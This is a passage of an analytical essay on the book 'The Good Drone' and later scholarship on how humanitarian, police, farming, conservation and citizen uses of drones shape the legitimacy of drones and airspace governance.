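Over those years EMSA's drones flew more than 14,700 hours in 58 operations for 16 countries. Most operations combined several tasks, so the totals don't show how many hours went to rescue and how many to border control. Many hours went to other work, such as looking for oil spills, checking on fishing boats and flying through ships' exhaust to measure the sulphur in their fuel. EMSA's record therefore gives little support to either the view that rescue is merely a cover for stopping migrants or Leggeri's claim, since rescue was one of many tasks.

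The money now going to border drones fits Jumbert's account better. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published in February, describes a €150 million funding call to help states buy uncrewed equipment for surveillance from the air and at sea. Frontex would eventually use this equipment in joint operations. A further €250 million call, opened in December 2025, covers drones, defences against drones and other technology for the EU's external borders. The plan's section on border management justifies the spending by citing threats, including hostile drones, and does not mention rescue.

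The humanitarian story may have served its purpose, so that officials no longer need it. It is equally possible that they never needed it much, because fear of Russia and of smugglers would have been enough to get the drones funded.

### Police drones and hobby pilots

According to Bracken-Roche, Sandvik (2016) argues in *The Public Order Drone* that people had come to ask how police could use drones more effectively rather than whether police should have them at all. The companion article by Sandvik and colleagues describes how supporters encouraged this by promoting drones as essential to a "21st century approach" to policing, firefighting, flood management and rescue. Grouping these uses together makes an objection to police surveillance seem like an objection to firefighting as well.

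Meanwhile, hobby pilots were damaging drones' reputation. They flew too close to airliners and crashed into police operations, and in the United States some delayed the landing of medical helicopters. Industry representatives increasingly described hobbyists as a source of disorder, and one called the period "amateur's hour". Sandvik and colleagues think this helps define the Good Drone, because companies can present their own drones as responsible by denouncing or educating the amateurs. Police also have an interest in this contrast, because careless hobbyists give them a reason to watch the sky, which they can do with drones.

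This can be checked against a real purchase, which Klauser (2022) studied in *Policing with the drone*. Police in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel bought their first drone in 2012 for their intervention squad, and later ones mostly to photograph car accidents. In 2015 they set up a working group of six people from different units to choose a better model. Klauser and a doctoral student followed the group's work, interviewed ten people and watched training sessions, flights and sales presentations. In September 2018 the canton's police authorities approved 60,000 Swiss francs for the new drone.

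Much of this supports Sandvik. The working group considered whether a drone would be useful, but all six members were police officers, and they wanted a machine that could serve more purposes than the old ones. One interviewee wanted something that could carry various sensors to disaster sites and factories, and added, "I don't know, there can be so many things". This sounds a lot like the solution in search of a problem that Sandvik and colleagues describe, although here it was the buyer who was looking for uses.

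The interviews also show how function creep can begin without anyone planning it. One officer dismissed public worries about privacy, saying that drone pictures were like panoramas taken from a tower, in which "you can't recognize much". Another suggested filming the onlookers at fires, since an arsonist is often among them. Both may be right about the flights they had in mind, but a promise based on the first kind of flight does not protect the privacy of someone in the crowd during the second. The police also photographed a local prison from the air to plan for a possible escape.

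Still, Klauser studied the police, not the canton's politicians or residents, so the study can't show that nobody in Neuchâtel debated whether the police should have drones. People elsewhere did debate this, as the mayor's ban in Seattle shows. The Neuchâtel officers' drone was also less capable than the sales talk suggests. Wind often kept it on the ground, trees and bridges blocked its view, and the pilots had to keep it in sight. They generally avoided flying in the city because the rules forbade flights over people. Some wanted a standing exemption, like the one that lets ambulances ignore traffic rules.

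The Swiss public seems to have trusted the police with drones. In a 2015 poll that Klauser cites, 72 percent supported police drones and 65 percent unarmed military ones, compared with 32 percent for hobby drones and 23 percent for commercial ones. Commercial drones thus had less support than hobby drones, even though the industry had complained about amateurs. The poll also casts doubt on the theory that drones need a humanitarian reputation before the public will accept them. In the American experiments a security purpose lowered support, so the Swiss result may reflect trust in the Swiss police more than attitudes to drones.

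The Neuchâtel police were more relaxed about hobbyists than Sandvik's account might suggest. An officer said they were not on a "witch hunt" and would send a patrol if someone reported a drone over a large gathering. The working group admitted that the police generally could not intercept a drone or identify it in flight. Elsewhere in Switzerland, police in Vaud bought guns that fire nets to stop drones, and Geneva's police were waiting for permission to use two young eagles.

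The EU has since moved towards the stricter view. It had more than two million registered drone operators by the end of 2024, and the Commission's plan would extend registration to anyone flying a drone above 100 grams. The plan also calls for police to be trained to counter dangerous drones and to use their own for "crowd control". These two aims match Sandvik's themes of the drone as a source of disorder and as a remedy for it.

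### Selling precision to farmers

Farm drones are meant to raise yields while reducing labour and waste. A drone with suitable sensors can show which part of a field needs water or has pests, so the farmer can treat only that part. Brad Bolman's chapter examines how manufacturers persuaded farmers that they needed such drones. In Bracken-Roche's summary, Bolman accepts that precision farming has always absorbed new technologies and that drones are just one more, but he objects to the kind of farmer the industry has in mind.

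Bolman takes that figure from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose "neoliberal man" approaches life as a series of investments. A farmer might leave a wet corner of a field unploughed out of habit, for the birds, or because a grandfather did, but a yield map shows it only as an area losing money. Bolman argues that recasting farmers as purely economic actors helps speed up drone sales, land speculation and surveillance, and so worsens global inequality in resources.

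Bolman's most persuasive evidence is historical. *A Prairie Drone Companion* (Bolman, 2015), a short essay that accompanies the chapter, points out that American journalists were announcing a drone revolution in farming long after one had happened in Japan. By 1999 Japanese farmers were flying more than 2,000 unmanned helicopters to spray, fertilise and sow. When Japanese and American agricultural engineers met in Florida in 1983, the Japanese wanted to talk about automation, but the Americans didn't see why their farmers would pay for it. One of the American engineers, W. F. McClure, said that American overproduction came from "brute force", meaning large acreages, large machines and powerful chemicals. Bolman concludes that somebody first had to make American farmers want precision.

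Marketing may have persuaded farmers to want drones, but a simpler explanation is that the product improved and its price fell. Bolman himself notes that early unmanned aircraft were unreliable, finicky and extremely expensive. A farmer who refused one in 1983 may have bought one thirty years later because it was better and cheaper. Separating the two explanations would require comparing farmers who faced the same prices but different amounts of marketing. The Japanese case shows that American farmers' lack of interest was not inevitable, but also that farmers took up drones in large numbers well before the campaign to improve the drone's image.

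Bolman's claim about inequality remains open. *The drone revolution meets the farm* (Huhn, 2025) describes a Michigan State University study, published in *Science*, which found that adoption varies with farm size, national policy and a country's level of development. Bolman would predict this uneven adoption, but it doesn't show that drones widened the gap, since large farms and rich countries tend to get most kinds of new equipment first. *The Promise and Tradeoffs of the 'drone Revolution' in Modern Agriculture* (2025) quotes Ben Belton and colleagues, who see "strong indications" that drones raise productivity and make farm work safer but say that nobody has yet evaluated these effects rigorously.

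### Counting orangutans and finding poachers

Serge Wich, Lorna Scott and Lian Pin Koh explain in *Wings for wildlife* (2017) that orangutans live across large areas of difficult terrain. Researchers estimate their numbers by counting nests in a small area and extrapolating, which is slow and expensive, so data are scarce. But an orangutan builds a new nest every night, and people had seen these nests from helicopters and planes. In 2011 Wich and Koh wondered whether a drone could photograph them. They wanted one they could afford and repair in the field, and ended up building it themselves from parts and instructions they found on the internet.

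Drones have worked reasonably well for surveying orangutan nests. According to *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images*, they detect fewer nests than people on the ground do, but the two counts correlate, and researchers can estimate orangutan density from the aerial one. Suppose people on foot find 100 nests in one area and 50 in another, while the drone finds 40 and 20. The drone misses most of the nests, but its counts still show that the first area has twice as many, and a correction based on the ground counts gives a usable total. The correction would fail in a forest where leaves hide a larger share of the nests, so someone still has to check part of the forest on foot.

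Photographs of a forest may also show people. In their Indonesian case, Wich, Scott and Koh recommend talking to local communities before flying, protecting the data, and working out what to do with images of illegal logging or poaching. Deciding what to do with those images is the hardest part, because villagers may reasonably regard the next orangutan survey as a police operation if researchers give the pictures to the police, while keeping quiet means withholding evidence of damage to the forest the researchers want to save. Consultation doesn't remove the difficulty, since the people consulted may include the loggers, but it forces the researchers to decide before they have photographed a particular person. Several years later, *Exploring the opportunities and risks of aerial monitoring for biodiversity conservation* (Millner, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2023), which Wich co-wrote, still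 called for guidelines.

In South Africa, the Dutch foundation ShadowView flew drones to catch rhino poachers. *ShadowView pilots drones in African parks to prevent poaching*, published by Spear's, traces the idea to military drone operators returning from Afghanistan. In 2014 the foundation announced that a poacher had been killed during one of its operations several months earlier. According to its account, carried by PC Tech Magazine (2014), it used information from the drone to give rangers "strategic directions". A ranger radioed that the poachers were heavily armed, and the rangers killed one of them in the firefight that followed. A Dutch television crew filmed the operation, and more than two million people watched the broadcast. Sandvik and colleagues place the killing in Kruger National Park, but ShadowView gives the location only as "the Greater Kruger Area", which also includes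 reserves outside the park.

In this case the drone's operators used it to send armed men towards other armed men. That makes them partly responsible for how the meeting was conducted, even though the drone didn't fire and rangers on an ordinary patrol might have met the same men with the same result. Poachers are dangerous, and the Game Rangers' Association of Africa, which Sandvik and colleagues cite, attributes about a thousand ranger deaths over ten years to the demand for illegal game. Operators could also use a drone to prevent a shoot-out, by warning rangers to wait for reinforcements. Sandvik and colleagues argue that monitoring animals and targeting poachers are morally different activities, and that talk of a "war on poaching" hides the difference. People's affection for rhinos then helps to justify methods they might question in ordinary policing.

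It isn't clear that anti-poaching drones save many rhinos, either. Spear's notes that with only a few drones for a vast park, a team needs luck to have one over the right place at the right time. Drone News Africa (2026) reports that South Africa's parks agency ended a drone trial in Kruger with another operator, UDS, because it judged the project not viable. UDS disputed this, and the trade site sides with the company.

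Unlike most of the book's contributors, Wich, Scott and Koh write as drone users. They belong to Conservation Drones, a team whose website announced their chapter. This gives them a reason to think well of the technology, and they are not the best judges of whether their work with orangutans helps manufacturers sell drones to border guards. But they know what a drone can do in a forest, and they compare drones with other ways of doing the same job, which much of the book's argument fails to do.

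Their experience also counts against the editors' suspicion that, in humanitarian work, the supply of drones came before the need. The two scientists needed a drone, found nothing suitable on the market and built their own. The editors can accept this, since they never claimed that every good use of drones is a pretence. Their argument that moral credit passes from one task to another also works better if some of the credit is deserved, because a fake success would soon stop being useful. But the case does mean that exposing the interests behind a drone project can't settle whether the project is worthwhile. To judge that, someone has to measure its results, for example by counting nests or people rescued at sea.

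## How reviewers and later researchers received the book

*The Good Drone* seems to have attracted few reviews, and those that are easy to find are friendly. The fullest is Ciara Bracken-Roche's, in the academic journal *Security Dialogue* in October 2018. Bracken-Roche thinks the chapters build well on one another, credits the authors with a balanced warning against "drone utopianism", and likes that the book makes readers ask whether people should use drones "just because they can be used".

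Bracken-Roche's review contains no explicit criticism. The closest it comes is the remark that "most of the authors" challenge optimism about drones, which implies that some don't. The exceptions are presumably Wich, Scott and Koh, who fly drones themselves.

The review is on the website of the editors' institute, PRIO, where Jumbert was a research director when the book came out, according to the institute's announcement. Bracken-Roche's judgement may still be right, but similar praise from a publication with no link to the editors would count for more.

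The geographer Derek Gregory thanked both editors for a copy in a March 2017 post on Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations, and mentioned having known Sandvik for several years. Gregory found it "wonderfully refreshing" that a book offered so many new ideas about drones, and complained only about the "usurious" price, though the e-book was affordable. Most of the post reproduces Routledge's summary and the list of chapters, so it is closer to a recommendation than a review.

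The Norwegian paper Ny Tid called the book "extraordinarily informative and intelligent" (in an English translation of its review) and recommended it to anyone interested in militarisation. To show what "good" can mean to a buyer, its reviewer pointed out that drones now do some of the dangerous work on construction sites, and that the book cites an American estimate that a severe injury can cost as much as $9 million.

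Ny Tid's reviewer makes two mistakes. The reviewer writes that UN forces in Congo and Mali received wider powers to use force as a result of better surveillance, but in Congo the Force Intervention Brigade got its mandate about eight months before the mission's first drone flew. The reviewer also writes of good drones that protect people and "evil drones" that feed a spiral of violence, as if these were two kinds of machine. The editors wanted to get away from that way of talking.

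None of the three reviewers asks how anyone could tell whether the Good Drone story had changed public opinion.

### What later researchers took from it

Some researchers cite the book only for a word or two, so a citation count would exaggerate its influence. *Domestic drone futures* (Jackman, 2022) borrows "ascendancy" to describe the spread of drones and "terrains" to describe the places where companies imagine drones' future.

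This is a pity, because Jackman's subject is close to the editors'. Jackman studies patents and designers' pictures of future cities. One Amazon patent, which appeared in July 2018, describes an airship warehouse at about 45,000 feet from which drones would deliver orders within minutes. Jackman argues that such images build confidence in a technology and make it seem normal before anyone has built it. If so, drones can begin to gain legitimacy well before one has rescued anybody. But few people read patents, and companies also file them to keep competitors out, so they are better evidence of what Amazon hoped to do than of what persuaded its customers.

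Thom Bolland's doctoral thesis, *The Construction of the Humanitarian UAV* (2020), quotes the editors' introduction on how "good" uses of drones affect "power relations and modes of governance". Bolland says that researchers had written little about this, and tries to fill the gap for humanitarian drones.

Bolland's answer differs from the editors' in emphasis. In Bolland's view, earlier research concentrated on military companies that wanted to blur the line between relief drones and armed ones. But aid organisations mostly use small and medium-sized drones, many of them from commercial firms, which attract less suspicion because they seem apolitical.

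Bolland's main example is the phrase "democratisation of technology", which aid organisations and companies use to mean that cheap, simple drones give ordinary people more power. Bolland thinks companies have come to define democratisation as access to a product rather than a say in how aid works. For instance, villagers might learn to fly a drone and map their valley but have no influence over what an agency does with the map.

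The distinction is useful, but the evidence for a wider corporate takeover is limited. Bolland studies interviews, fieldwork and documents through discourse analysis, which examines how people give meaning to something. This method can show whose vocabulary has caught on, but not that companies control more of humanitarian work than they did before drones arrived. Bolland also slightly overstates the contrast with earlier research, since Bolman's chapter on farming is about commercial persuasion.

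Other researchers have taken up similar questions, though it isn't clear that the book influenced them. In *The social construction of the humanitarian health drone*, Castellon (2020) finds that utopian visions promote a favourable picture of a future with drones, and proposes studying these visions to help governments regulate in a balanced way. This resembles the editors' warning about utopianism.

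Wang, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting value sensitivity in the humanitarian use of drones*, draw on several of Sandvik's articles and respond to the worry with five values and five key questions for aid organisations to consider when deciding whether and how to start a drone project. Part of their evidence comes from interviews in a landslide area of Nepal, where an organisation had used drones to map unstable ground after the 2015 earthquake. They found tension between what people hoped the technology would do and what it could deliver. They also found that earlier literature had paid less attention to possible conflicts between profit and humanitarian goals, which is close to the editors' concern about industry.

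Wang and colleagues use "good drones" as another name for humanitarian drones, which "offer novel solutions" in disaster relief. They keep the quotation marks but drop Sandvik and Jumbert's doubts about the phrase. An aid worker who reads the article will learn how to run a drone project more carefully, but may not ask how the name benefits the manufacturer.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms, takes up the wider question with the example of a drone that maps flood damage accurately but does not record unequal protection or neglected housing. This closely resembles Kaufmann's point that sensors influence what counts as an emergency. For the humanitarian framing of drones, though, the paper draws on Wang and colleagues and other critics of humanitarian technology.

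### Drones in the hands of citizens

The most direct challenge to the editors' suspicion is *The Good Drone: How Social Movements Democratize Surveillance* (2020) by Austin Choi-Fitzpatrick, a political sociologist at the University of San Diego. According to the publisher's summary, carried by Penguin Random House, Choi-Fitzpatrick found that people use small drones "disproportionately for good", mostly for peaceful, socially useful purposes. The summary does not present the book as a reply to Sandvik and Jumbert.

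The argument starts from the high cost of satellites and helicopters, which used to leave the view from above largely to governments and wealthy companies. With a cheap camera drone, a protest movement can estimate the size of its own march and dispute the official figure, or a human rights group can document an abuse behind a wall. In *Using Drones to Disrupt the Status Quo*, Choi-Fitzpatrick dates the first use of a drone to document a protest to a 2011 event against Vladimir Putin.

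In an earlier article, *Drones for Good* (2014), Choi-Fitzpatrick complained that attention to governments' drones obscures these opportunities. The complaint also applies to Sandvik and Jumbert's book, because its chapters deal with armies, peacekeepers, border agencies, police, farmers and scientists, and none is devoted to protesters or journalists.

The claim that drones mostly do good is harder to assess. The Good Drone Lab, Choi-Fitzpatrick's research group, began with baseline estimates of non-violent drone use, and Choi-Fitzpatrick had students investigate what people mainly use drones for. But the result depends on what one counts. If 99 flights map forests and one drops a grenade on a bus, 99 percent of the flights are benign, a figure that leaves out how much harm the attack did. The finding also predates the mass use of small armed drones in Ukraine, so a new count is needed to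 know whether it still holds.

Ny Tid also reviewed this book. The reviewer objected that Choi-Fitzpatrick more or less skips the difficult questions about drone warfare, and thought some of the book stated the obvious. But the reviewer agreed that drones can serve as a counterweight to the state, citing footage from China of blindfolded Uyghur prisoners being led to a train.

Sandvik and Jumbert could accept all of these examples. Their argument is about how other people use drones' good reputation, and more good drones give manufacturers and governments more of that reputation to use. In the companion article, Sandvik and colleagues also ask how the aid sector's problems come to be seen as having "drone solutions", and that question applies even where the drone works well.

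The two books differ on who gains more when aerial cameras become cheap. Drones give protesters a view they never had. They also let police, who already had helicopters, watch more often and for less money, and governments can ban everyone else from flying. Choi-Fitzpatrick acknowledged in 2014 that the technology can serve both sides and called for guidelines on its use. Guidelines would restrain a well-meaning activist more than a government that wants to identify demonstrators, so the balance probably depends on the country. Footage of police violence can lead to a prosecution where courts and newspapers are free, but elsewhere the police may use similar footage to find the person who filmed it.

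### Looking at civilian drones through war

Arthur Bradley and Antonio Cerella (2019) argue in *Droneland*, a short introduction to a set of *Security Dialogue* articles, that most theorists still think of civilian drones in terms of military ones. In their view, these theorists treat a police drone as a sign of militarisation and the people below it as passive targets.

Bradley and Cerella begin with Gatwick Airport, where a civilian drone allegedly disrupted hundreds of flights in December 2018, apparently flown by a citizen against the state. They also mention artists, journalists, activists and people who fly for fun, and call for a theory of domestic drones that takes such people seriously.

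They don't name Sandvik and Jumbert's book, and their objection applies to only part of it. Krasmann's chapter starts from targeted killing, and the editors' argument ends with the Good Drone returning to warfare, but Bolman's chapter on farmers and Wich's on orangutans have little to do with either. The objection is stronger on hobby pilots, because the companion article treats them mainly as a contrast to responsible operators and gives less attention to why people enjoy flying drones.

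The editors could also answer that theorists aren't the only people who make the military comparison. Critics in Soesilo and Sandvik's survey of aid workers made it too, and an aid agency has to deal with that association whether or not it is reasonable. Bradley and Cerella's own collection shows how hard the comparison is to avoid. One of its two full-length articles is about weaponised drones as a form of paramilitary policing. Their introduction gives prominence to the Dallas police's killing of Micah Johnson in 2016, reportedly the first "drone strike" on American soil, although the police used a ground robot.

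But Bradley and Cerella are right that the comparison can hide ordinary motives. The Neuchâtel police used their later drones mostly to photograph car accidents, and Klauser's study of them would have been less informative if Klauser had looked only for soldiers' habits.

Beryl Pong, who leads the Centre for Drones and Culture at the University of Cambridge, has since brought the question "what makes a drone good?" to a wider audience. In *What Makes a Drone “Good”?* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Pong discusses how to assess whether a drone is good by looking at its social and political setting, an approach close to the editors' own. Pong trained in English literature and, according to AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2026), reads technologies closely, as one would a text. The episode ends with drone light shows as a new form of cultural expression. People enjoy these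 shows even though they involve no rescue or surveillance. The editors' list of meanings of "good", which runs from efficiency to global justice, has no obvious place for a drone that is good because it is beautiful.

### Sandvik's later argument about airspace

Sandvik's own view of what is at stake has also changed. In November 2025, at the end of a five-year Norwegian research project on drones in civil airspace (RegulAIR), Sandvik's *Aeropeace in airspace* (2025) described what the researchers had expected in 2020. They thought they would watch low airspace slowly turn into a marketplace. Delivery drones would fly along aerial corridors, and the law would settle questions of safety, surveillance and pilot training.

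Sandvik contrasts the earlier drone war, fought with Predators and Reapers, with the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, in which both armies use small armed drones on an unprecedented scale. She stresses that Russia is waging an illegal war and Ukraine is defending itself, but sees many legal and ethical problems in how these drones are developed and used. Elsewhere in Europe, reported drone sightings near airports rose sharply in 2025, and governments began to treat them as a matter of national defence. The British air force sent a counter-drone unit to Denmark, and politicians discussed a "drone wall" of sensors, jamming equipment and weapons.

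Sandvik experienced this on a small scale on the way to a workshop in Lithuania, when balloons from Belarus closed Vilnius airport and the flight had to land in Kaunas. Tourists in Vilnius already rode in balloons, and smugglers used them to send cigarettes and other goods, but few people had felt threatened. After the airport closed four times in a week, the president of the European Commission called the balloons a hybrid attack, meaning a hostile act short of open war.

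Critical security studies, the field in which Sandvik places this work, examines how people come to treat something as a threat and who gains or loses by it. The balloon case almost reverses the book's account of rescues making other drones look more innocent, since here a war makes other flying objects look more dangerous. Labelling smugglers' balloons a security threat may sometimes be correct, because a hostile government could use them as cover. But it also moves the problem from the police to the armed forces, and Sandvik worries that low airspace will become a theatre of war in which defence and attack are hard to tell apart.

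Sandvik accepts that governments have to prevent attacks, jamming and illegal incursions, and calls this "negative" peace, the mere absence of violence and disruption. One way to pursue it is to ban civilian drones, but a ban mainly stops people who follow the rules. Denmark banned them for five days while it hosted EU meetings, and the island where the city of Tromsø lies has a permanent ban.

"Aeropeace", Sandvik's word for a peaceful sky, therefore also needs a "positive" side, which includes fairness, trust and democratic control. For this reason, Sandvik now proposes treating low airspace as a public common, a resource that everyone shares. Unlike outer space, which is a common because no state owns it, low airspace would stay under national authority, but voters would help decide what it is for, and a government could not make some communities less safe to protect others. Companies,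 whose trade was the main reason for reorganising the airspace in 2020, could still fly drones there but would have to fit in with what the public wants from it.

The proposal is clearer about who should decide than about how. A national election is a clumsy way to choose, for example, between faster blood deliveries to a hospital and quiet for the people under the route. Emergencies are harder still, because an official with minutes to close an airport can't consult anyone. The public could set the rules beforehand and demand an explanation afterwards, which would fit Sandvik's emphasis on accountability. Sandvik doesn't specify which institutions would do this, and offers the essay as an invitation to discussion.
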